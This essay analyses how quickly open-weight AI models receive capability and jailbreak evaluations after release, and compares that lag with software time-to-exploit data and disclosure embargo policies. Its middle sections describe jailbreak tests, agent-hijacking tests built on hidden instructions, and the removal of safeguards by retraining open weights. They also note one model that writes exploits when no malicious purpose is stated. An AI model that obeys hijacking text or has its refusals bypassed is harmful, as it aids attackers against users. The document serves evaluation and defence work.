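The lag depends heavily on whether it is counted from the hosted release or the weights release. K3's evaluation came 7 days after its hosted release, the same as V4 Pro's. The evaluators were no quicker with K3, but had an 11-day head start because Moonshot delayed releasing the weights. For the five 2026 models, the median lag is 20 days from the weights release and 34 days from the hosted release. K2 Thinking's lag was 36 days by either measure, so much of the apparent improvement since late 2025 may have come from developers holding back weights.

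Including R1 makes the earlier improvement look larger than it was, because CAISI published its R1 results together with those for two later DeepSeek models. Without R1, the gap still fell sharply in 2025 and early 2026, from 56 days to 36 to 7, but this decline is based on only three models.

Press reports add to the confusion about day zero. Cyber Security News, for example, dates GLM-5.2's release under an open-weight licence to 13 June, when only subscribers could use it. Treating that date as the weights release would add three days to every lag calculated for the model.

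The trend looks better if private testers are included. The median lag to the first capability evaluation by anyone was 44 days for the three 2025 models and 9 days for the five from 2026, or 12 days if measured from the hosted release. R1's lag falls from 253 days to 44 because METR tested it long before CAISI published anything.

But some of these early tests were narrow. Semgrep tested whether GLM-5.2 could find one kind of flaw, which lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. eWeek reports that the model scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Two configurations of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% and 28%. The results may help a company choose a tool for checking its code, but they give little indication of what an attacker could do.

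Evaluators can also reach different verdicts. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the two models showed comparable technical depth on self-contained tasks, but that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a test of long attacks, where Opus 4.6 did better.

### Why safeguard tests never come first

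No safeguard evaluation in the table came before the first known attack. This is partly true by definition, because an evaluation that gets past a model's refusals is itself an attack. An evaluation can come first only if it fails to get past them and somebody else later succeeds. For V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, the gap is zero because both dates come from the same publication.

Safeguard evaluations of the seven models came 5 to 66 days after the weights were released, with a median of 17 days. The median for the same models' first capability evaluations was 20 days. Safeguard evaluations came later than capability evaluations for five of the models but much earlier for R1 and K3.1 Pro, so they are not consistently slower.

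Private groups did most of the jailbreak testing. CAISI published jailbreak results for R1 and GLM-5.2, but its reports on K2 Thinking and V4 Pro had none. The government reports on K3 and K3.1 Pro noted that the models did not refuse hacking tasks, but included no jailbreak tests. The first government jailbreak results came 253 days after release for R1 and 84 days after release for V4 Pro, which CAISI included for comparison in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

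How quickly FAR.AI published also depends on which release counts as day zero. Its test of V4 Pro appeared 17 days after that model's weights were released, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* appeared 5 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's were. Both appeared 17 days after the hosted release of the model they tested. As with CAISI's two GLM reports, the whole difference comes from the hold on the weights.

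### The models that few people tested

The eight models in the table probably have shorter evaluation and attack lags than a typical release. AISI tracks the most capable open-weight models, CAISI has concentrated on the leading Chinese ones, and attackers tend to prefer capable, well-known models. It isn't clear which way this selection biases the gap.

A much broader review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It covers how developers and others evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four criteria, numbered PE1 to PE4, for "proportional evaluation", which takes account of the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

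Paskov and colleagues trace the problem to evaluation practices designed largely for closed models. Someone testing a closed model can assume that users won't alter its weights, but this is a poor assumption for a model that anyone can download. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 seems to reflect these practices, since it covered no versions with their safeguards removed, whereas OpenAI directly addressed the risk of altered weights through its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

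RAND's result concerns the kind of evaluation a model gets, not its timing. An evaluation done soon after release can still miss the risks specific to open weights.

The number of models is itself a problem. Developers released 37 families in 16 months, about one every 13 days, while the seven government reports behind the table appeared over 14 months, roughly one every ten weeks. Some models have a government score only because they were included for comparison in another model's report. For example, Digital Today reports that V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in CAISI's evaluation, which means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task were three times as high.

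A fair average would have to include models still waiting for an evaluation. For example, if evaluators had tested 15 of the 37 families, each within a week, the median lag for the tested families would be a week at most, but the median for all 37 would be unknown because more than half would still be waiting.

For severe risks, it is sensible to concentrate testing on the most capable models, because a weak model that nobody has tested probably can't do much damage. But it is hard to know which models are weak. Z.ai published no results on hacking for GLM-5.2, yet CAISI concluded that it was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time.

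### What takes the time

Three of CAISI's reports give enough detail to date the testing separately from publication. CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026, so testing must have ended by the end of those months. For GLM-5.2, it gives the exact day it completed the assessment.

| Model | Weights release to end of testing | End of testing to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | At most 24 days | At least 12 days |
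| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At most 6 days | At least 1 day |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 days | 9 days |

Publication thus accounted for at least a third of the lag for K2 Thinking and 29% for GLM-5.2. It isn't clear what CAISI did in that time. Checking for mistakes is worthwhile, and a report that criticises a foreign company may need approval from several officials. But CAISI could publish sooner and make corrections later. It already updates published reports, and changed the one on V4 Pro the day after publishing it.

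CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers and says that testing through the developers' APIs could have produced different results, especially on safeguards. But an evaluator that insists on using its own servers can't start testing during a hold unless the developer shares the weights early.

Setting up a very large model takes work, and small details can affect its scores. CAISI needed several kinds of high-end graphics chip for GLM-5.2. It ran a compressed version with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, apparently the same version that Z.ai offers its users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a mistake in the set-up had made the model perform worse. Without a particular prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower.

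Size can't be the main cause of delay, though, because V4 Pro was one of the largest open-weight models and CAISI tested it within 6 days. The scope of the tests probably explains more of the delay. CAISI ran nine capability benchmarks on each model, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and eight of them were the same. For V4 Pro, it saved some effort by estimating the hacking score from part of a benchmark. For GLM-5.2, it added ExploitBench, which it had to adapt to its own software, and also tested safeguards and agent hijacking.

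These additions involve a lot of trial and error. In the hijacking test, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each pairing of 4 malicious tasks with 3 places to hide the instructions. This required testing up to 372 combinations per model before the final test on fresh examples. People also have to design such tests and check the results, so staff time may limit testing as much as computing power does.

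Expert grading would add more time, but CAISI mostly avoided it. CAISI used other AI models to grade whether GLM-5.2 had complied with dangerous requests, and it measured how detailed the biology answers were without checking whether they were correct. This presumably saved days or weeks, but it did not establish whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

Tests that alter the weights, through retraining or other tampering, are harder still. Casper and colleagues point out that these tests take a lot of computing power, which makes them difficult to run on thousands of models, and call for shared infrastructure that balances efficiency with thoroughness.

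### Can standing tests shorten the lag?

One way to save time is to run a fixed set of automated tests on every new model, and several organisations now do something like this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers similar harmless ones, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come top. Artificial Analysis sensibly runs open-weight models on its own machines without added filters, much as a downloader would.

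A day later, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that another tracker had found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The tracker is probably Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contains 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, promises to test each new release and publish every result, which would greatly reduce the selection problem. It also tests agent hijacking and keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them.

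Neither project has yet shown that it shortens the lag. The Artificial Analysis index came out 27 days after K3.1 Pro's weights, so the next major release will be the first chance to see whether it helps. Gray Swan puts a single date on each report, and that date could be when the model was released or when it was tested. Publishing both dates would let outsiders calculate the lag.

Still, CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro suggests that a standing set of tests could be run quickly. CAISI ran nine mostly automated benchmarks on a very large model in under a week, and an organisation that no longer had to choose its tests or write a long report could publish almost immediately.

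The bigger limitation is that such tests leave out some harmful uses. The Artificial Analysis index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests while building exploits when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. A model like that could do well on the index and still help attackers. The index's first version also omits malicious tool use by agents and non-consensual sexual imagery, although such imagery from open image and video models has already caused plenty of harm.

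Success rates for a single attempt can also be falsely reassuring, because nobody would cut off an attacker on a private machine after the first few failures. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker making 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 6% of the time against the first model (1 − 0.997²⁰) and 91% against the second (1 − 0.886²⁰).

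*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its automated jailbreak search on closed models, reports that adding human expertise produced about ten times as many widely effective jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI promises to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but the first version included no open-weight models.

None of these refusal tests measures what a model could do after someone removed its refusals or retrained it. Measuring that would take something closer to OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which is much harder to automate. Standing tests are better suited to giving a quick first result while slower evaluations continue.

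## How soon software flaws are exploited

Eight model releases are too few to show how quickly attackers usually move, but security researchers have far more data on a similar race between people who fix software flaws and people who exploit them. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). That average leaves out flaws that nobody attacked. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

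### From discovery to attack

A researcher, the software's developer, an attacker or an AI model first has to find the flaw. A well-meaning finder tells the developer, who writes a patch. The two often agree on an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret until the patch is ready.

Once a flaw is public, it usually gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each flaw its own number. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds details, though no longer promptly for every flaw. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 2026 NIST has prioritized flaws with known attacks, software the federal government uses and other critical software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and companies such as VulnCheck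 keep longer ones.

A patch protects only those who install it. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) cites data from the security company Edgescan suggesting that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to learn what flaw it fixes.

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, and an n-day if they first exploited it afterwards. Some other definitions don't require an attack. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* includes definitions that count a flaw as a zero-day if it becomes public before the developer knows about it, or before a fix exists.

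### Where the clock starts

Time to exploit is the number of days between the disclosure or patching of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. Companies start and stop the clock at different points, which can change the result a good deal. Take an invented flaw:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes a patch and an advisory | 1 June |
| First known attack | 5 June |
| CVE entry appears | 8 June |
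| CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue | 20 June |

Mandiant counts from the patch to exploitation, which gives 4 days for this flaw. VulnCheck counts from the CVE entry, which gives −3 days because exploitation came first. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from publication to CISA's listing, which would be 12 days if publication means the CVE entry. Google would call the flaw an n-day, but VulnCheck would count it among those that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication.

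According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity acknowledged that the CVE date is a simplification because people can learn of a flaw from other public sources. The CVE entry can also come long after the discovery, as Unit 42 found when it studied the Exploit Database, the largest public collection of exploits.

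How soon a flaw is exploited also depends on what counts as an exploit. jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticises a public dashboard of that name for not defining the term. An exploit could be code that works once, code that works reliably on many systems, or code that someone has used in a real attack. Code that works once can appear long before a real attack, which may never happen.

### Mandiant's average falls below zero

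Mandiant's series is probably the best-known evidence that attackers are getting faster. The early figures come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the later ones from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
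| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

An average can be negative because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 80 days before its patch and four others 3, 5, 12 and 25 days after theirs. The mean is (−80 + 3 + 5 + 12 + 25) / 5 = −7 days, though four of the five attacks came after the patch and the median is 5 days. A negative mean doesn't show that attackers reached the median flaw before its patch, which is how xm4ch1ne interprets Mandiant's negative values.

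However, 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days, and only 41 were n-days (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). If the five-day average covers all 138 flaws and each zero-day counts as zero, the n-days must have averaged 138 × 5 / 41 ≈ 17 days. If zero-days count as negative, the n-day average was even longer. In either case, users had more time on average to install a patch for an n-day than the five-day figure suggests.

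The mix of flaws also affects the trend. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives two reasons for the fall in 2023: zero-days considerably outnumbered n-days, and attackers exploited n-days sooner. Only the second means that defenders had less time after a patch. For example, if attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and n-days an average of 60 days after it, the overall average is 20 days after the patch when half the flaws are zero-days. It falls to 4 days when 70% are zero-days, even though attackers exploit neither type any sooner.

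### VulnCheck's figures for early 2026

VulnCheck's newest data covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Its report also breaks down the 884 flaws from 2025. For each period, the first row of the table includes two flaws that had no published CVE entry.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
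|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the share in the first row was 23.6% in 2024, so it rose in 2025 and then fell back. This pattern is much less alarming than Mandiant's.

Attackers had exploited 38% of the flaws within 31 days of publication in 2025, and 39% in early 2026. The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, largely because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the total. Garrity (2026) concludes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that attackers are reaching flaws much faster overall, but the table suggests a more limited change.

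Within those first 31 days, exploitation shifted from before publication to after it. In six months of 2026, VulnCheck recorded nearly as many flaws in the 1-to-31-day group as in all of 2025. Attackers may have become quicker at using published flaws, or CVE entries may now appear sooner, which would move the same attacks from the first row to the second.

### What happens to 1,000 flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU had 48,150 for all of 2025.

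Imagine 1,000 newly published flaws. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of them, or 14, and that the timing follows VulnCheck's figures for early 2026. Rounded to whole flaws, the results are:

| First known attack | Flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 3 |
| 1 to 31 days later | 2 |
| 32 to 365 days later | 5 |
| More than a year later | 4 |
| None | 986 |

Attackers exploit some of the 14 flaws within days, and 5 of them (36%) by the end of the first month. Exploitation is still rare across all 1,000 flaws, of which those 5 make up only 0.5%.

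The average covers only the 14 exploited flaws, because the other 986 have no attack date. The median for all 1,000 is unknown for the same reason. Cataloguing another 1,000 harmless flaws would halve the share that attackers exploit to 0.7%, but it wouldn't change the average.

If an organisation rushed to patch all 1,000 flaws, it would spend most of its effort on ones nobody attacks. Ignoring them all would be worse, because it can't know in advance which five are urgent. CISA's guidance is a sensible compromise that sets priorities by risk and recommends patching within as little as three days when, for example, there is evidence of attacks or the system is exposed to the internet.

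Severity scores help only partly with this choice. Zero Day Clock, the dashboard that jericho criticised, recorded attacks within 90 days of publication on 270 of every 10,000 critical flaws and 92 of every 10,000 high-severity ones. So about 97% of critical flaws had no recorded attack in that time. Yet 61% of the flaws that attackers used were rated below critical, because far more flaws have those lower ratings.

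The 1.4% figure is rough. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a half-year by the number of CVE entries published in the same half-year. But 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, which means many of the 495 belong to earlier years' totals. The Zero Day Clock site does not divide the two counts, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of entries without any change in attacks.

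According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), Google tracked only flaws disclosed in 2026 and had found attacks on 0.23% of them by the end of August. This comparison is cleaner, but 0.23% is almost certainly too low as a final figure, because attackers will exploit some of these flaws later and Google doesn't see every attack. Either way, well over 95% of flaws have no known attack.

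### Whether AI has made attackers faster

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws people find. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing", as Cornelißen reports. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws when Microsoft released the patches (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Cisco's Talos group found that CVE entries rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%.

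It is harder to tell whether AI has shortened the time from disclosure to attack. ExploitBench results show that the best models can write exploits for known flaws, but not how often attackers use them this way or how much time they save by doing so.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, and n-days, which make up the rest, rose from about 2.6 to 6.6. N-days therefore account for roughly four of the seven extra flaws a month.

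This is what one would expect if AI were helping attackers turn patches into exploits. Google's researchers call that explanation "possible", a weaker claim than the headline in Greig (2026), in *Google*, that AI "fuels exploitation". More n-day attacks also don't necessarily mean faster ones. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, about the same as in the 2024 and 2025 groups (196 and 194). Because many more flaws were published in 2026, a smaller share of them were exploited that early.

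Individual cases can be misleading because AI may have found the flaw without helping anyone attack it. For example, an AI agent called Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. Google's account doesn't show that any of them used AI to write their exploit.

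Attackers do not seem especially likely to exploit flaws found by AI. Garrity tracked 1,061 such flaws, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws overall. This is slightly surprising, because Google found that half of the flaws likely discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Many of the AI-found flaws are recent, though, so attackers may exploit more of them later.

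There is some direct evidence of attackers using AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. But Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said that an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized" (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as part of an operation.

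Kutscher also did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Rapid7's evidence is more relevant to current models because it covers the months after closed models became much better at hacking. Neither company can easily tell how an attacker wrote an exploit on a private computer, so AI's role may be larger than it appears in their reports.

Counting public exploits doesn't settle whether attackers have become faster either. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025, covering 16.5% more same-year flaws than the year before, but it links much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject supposed exploits on GitHub is that they contain no exploit code. A study that used such posts to date the first exploit could find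 that AI had shortened the time to exploit even if attackers were no faster.

### What the datasets miss

Researchers can record an attack only if somebody detects it. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system, and put deliberately vulnerable copies of the software online to detect attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. By 4 December none of OpenEMR's flaws were in CISA's catalogue. Without VulnCheck's vulnerable copies, the recorded time to exploit might have been weeks longer, or the attacks might never have been recorded.

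Such traps, known as honeypots, work much better for some kinds of software than others. The ones Zero Day Clock uses have recorded attacks on 45% of the known exploited flaws in network devices, but only 2% of those in operating systems and none in Apple's products. Even when investigators find an attack, they may not know when attacks on that flaw began. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that companies often keep the date of the first attack private or give only a month or quarter. Mandiant has to estimate some dates and considers its figures conservative.

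Each company also sees a different set of flaws. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495 exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 in its own catalogue and 82 in CISA's. A third of VulnCheck's flaws are in website management systems, mostly WordPress plugins, which several specialist companies monitor closely. Rapid7 reports an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation, with 71% of exploitation in the first week, but it tracked only 43 newly exploited flaws that quarter. All were of high or critical severity, and one would expect attackers to use such flaws first.

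The choice between mean and median also matters within a single dataset. In Rapid7's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, while the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. A few old flaws can raise the mean by weeks, so it can be a poor guide to a typical flaw.

Long-term trends are even less reliable. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* cites the dashboard's median time from disclosure to first observed exploit, which fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021. Mandiant's average for 2018–19 was 63 days, about two years shorter than the dashboard's 2018 figure, because the two used different samples and methods.

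jericho points out that almost nobody was cataloguing exploited flaws in 2018. Researchers who started later would have missed many of the quick attacks from that year and caught the slow ones. For recent flaws the bias runs the other way. By early December, a flaw published in January 2026 could have a recorded lag of 11 months at most, and slower attacks on it had yet to happen. Together these biases would produce a falling trend even if attackers had always moved at the same speed. Zero Day Clock now begins its chart of exploited technologies in 2021 because earlier coverage isn't comparable.

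Public catalogues also leave out flaws that their finders keep secret. RAND's *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights* (2017) used a dataset of zero-day flaws and exploits to study how long they last and how often different people find the same one. Time to exploit can't measure either, because it is counted from when the flaw is disclosed or patched.

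## Embargoes and disclosure deadlines in software

A flaw's finder has some control over when attackers learn about it. Publishing at once tells them before a fix exists, but a developer who hears about the flaw privately may take months over a fix or never write one. Many security researchers follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the developer.
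2. Both keep it secret during an agreed embargo.
3. The developer writes and tests a fix.
4. The finder and the developer announce the flaw and the fix together.
5. Users install the fix.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can act as a go-between. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center tries to verify a vulnerability report, decides whether to take the case, contacts the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) and plans the announcement.

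A software fix protects users only once it reaches their devices, which may depend on several companies. Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, describes an "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip company may have fixed its driver, but phone owners don't get the fix until the phone's maker builds it into an update.

### How long the rules allow

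CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, even if no patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the same limit. Other organisations set longer or shorter deadlines.

| Rule | Time limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since October 2000 | 45 days | Active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, flaws in a standard |
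| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, with details published 30 days after a timely fix | 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready; 7 days in total for flaws under attack |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Flaws under attack or already public, vendor's request, rare special cases |
| Linux distributions list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | Reporters should not ask for longer |
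| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 extra days if a fix is progressing; 7 days in total for flaws under attack |

These limits cover different parts of the process. The Linux list is a private mailing list for the makers of Linux distributions, the versions of the operating system that people install. Someone who finds a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before writing to the list, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The 14 days are therefore for packaging a finished kernel fix, whereas Project Zero's 90 days include the time to write one.

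In July 2025 Google Project Zero also began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product and the disclosure deadline. Companies that depend on the product then know to expect a fix, and attackers learn little because Project Zero withholds all technical details. It was still updating its list of these notices in November 2026.

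Ten days later, Project Zero replaced its main rule. For flaws fixed before day 90, it used to publish the details 30 days after the fix, and now publishes them on day 90. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for 30 days gives a false sense of secrecy. But the new rule can delay publication as well as speed it up. Details of a flaw fixed on day 85 now come out on day 90 instead of day 115, while those of a flaw fixed on day 20 come out on day 90 instead of day 50, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. The main benefit of the new rule is that it is simpler. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has to agree with each vendor on whether a flaw counts as fixed.

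Project Zero sets the same deadline regardless of a flaw's severity, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives less time for severe flaws, which makes sense for maintainers who can't fix everything at once, because attackers can do more damage with those flaws.

### Why small, short embargoes work better

Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports of software flaws with third parties, even those the flaws affect. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that sharing under embargo has led to a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

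The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten recipients (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% with fifty. A longer embargo also raises the risk, because each recipient has more time to make a mistake.

The Linux list tries to limit both risks. Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to prepare the fix, and must report and investigate any leak. A distribution can join only if it has a record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, since a slow one would gain little from advance notice. Openwall recorded 44 embargoes on the list between January and July 2025, with a median length of seven days. At least five ran past the 14-day limit, four of them by less than a day.

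Even a short embargo can fail without anyone leaking. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw in Linux, later called Dirty Frag. Following standard procedure, Kim posted the fix publicly without mentioning security and explained its importance only to a closed list. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) reports that an outsider noticed the change, understood what it meant and disclosed the flaw publicly. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) adds that so many vendors use the Linux kernel that a fully coordinated release is impossible.

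### The best time to disclose

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model how a body acting in the public interest would set a disclosure deadline when the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the cost of attacks on its customers, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A shorter deadline pushes the vendor to patch sooner, but if the vendor misses it, attackers learn of a flaw that has no patch yet.

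An invented example shows the trade-off. A responsive vendor finishes its patch shortly before its deadline, on day 40 or day 80 depending on the deadline. A slow vendor needs 60 days whatever the deadline. A secret flaw causes an average of 1 unit of harm a day, because some attackers find it themselves, and a public, unpatched one causes 10 units a day.

| | 45-day deadline | 90-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
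| Responsive vendor | 40 × 1 = 40 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Slow vendor | 45 × 1 + 15 × 10 = 195 | 60 × 1 = 60 |

The 45-day deadline causes less harm overall if fewer than about 23% of vendors are slow. If attackers find secret flaws more often, so that each flaw causes 3 units of harm a day instead of 1, that threshold rises to 53%.

AI is probably having this effect. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the shorter limits by arguing that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and Project Zero makes the same argument. But the model also shows why a deadline can be too short. Project Zero is cutting its limit in stages, partly because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they couldn't yet fix. Some vendors might also give up on a deadline they thought they couldn't meet.

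### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

A shorter deadline helps only if vendors respond to it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. This finding supports the idea behind deadlines, though the data predates AI tools that find flaws in bulk.

Project Zero's record also looks good. By July 2025 it had 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline on its tracker, and only 95 had become public without a patch. For flaws reported since February 2015, when vendors could first get 14 extra days, the results were:

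| Outcome | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 (84.5%) |
| Fixed in the 14 extra days | 238 (12.4%) |
| Published without a patch | 60 (3.1%) |

Project Zero's researchers had previously let vendors choose the date, and many fixes took more than six months. The improvement is striking, but there was no control group. Some vendors admitted to putting Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes. The record doesn't show how many vendors could meet a 30-day limit. One fix in eight needed the extra 14 days, which Project Zero has now abolished.

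### Spectre and Meltdown

Project Zero had extended its deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws by July 2025. The longest case was Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that could let a program read data it should not be able to access. They stayed under embargo for 216 days, until January 2018.

Processors are much harder to fix than ordinary software. Chip makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to prepare changes, and the chips already in people's computers could not be replaced. A 90-day deadline would probably have left most users exposed.

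The embargo still ended several days before the planned date. Linux developers had been making large and unusual changes in public, and outsiders began to guess why. Some smaller operating system projects had heard late or not at all, and Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, so these groups had to react with little or no preparation.

Companies understandably kept the group small, but the people they left out also had users to protect. A possible compromise is to keep a long embargo among those who must write the fixes and tell more people shortly before it ends. Alexander, in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, recommends this for hardware flaws and suggests about seven days' notice once the date is final. The person who found Zenbleed, a later processor flaw, gave the Linux list two days' notice, which its members appreciated.

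### Project Glasswing and the backlog of repairs

Coordinated disclosure assumes that developers can fix flaws about as fast as others report them. Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic has given trusted defenders access to Mythos since April 2026, tests that assumption. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes running totals for that work (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
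|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, many without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

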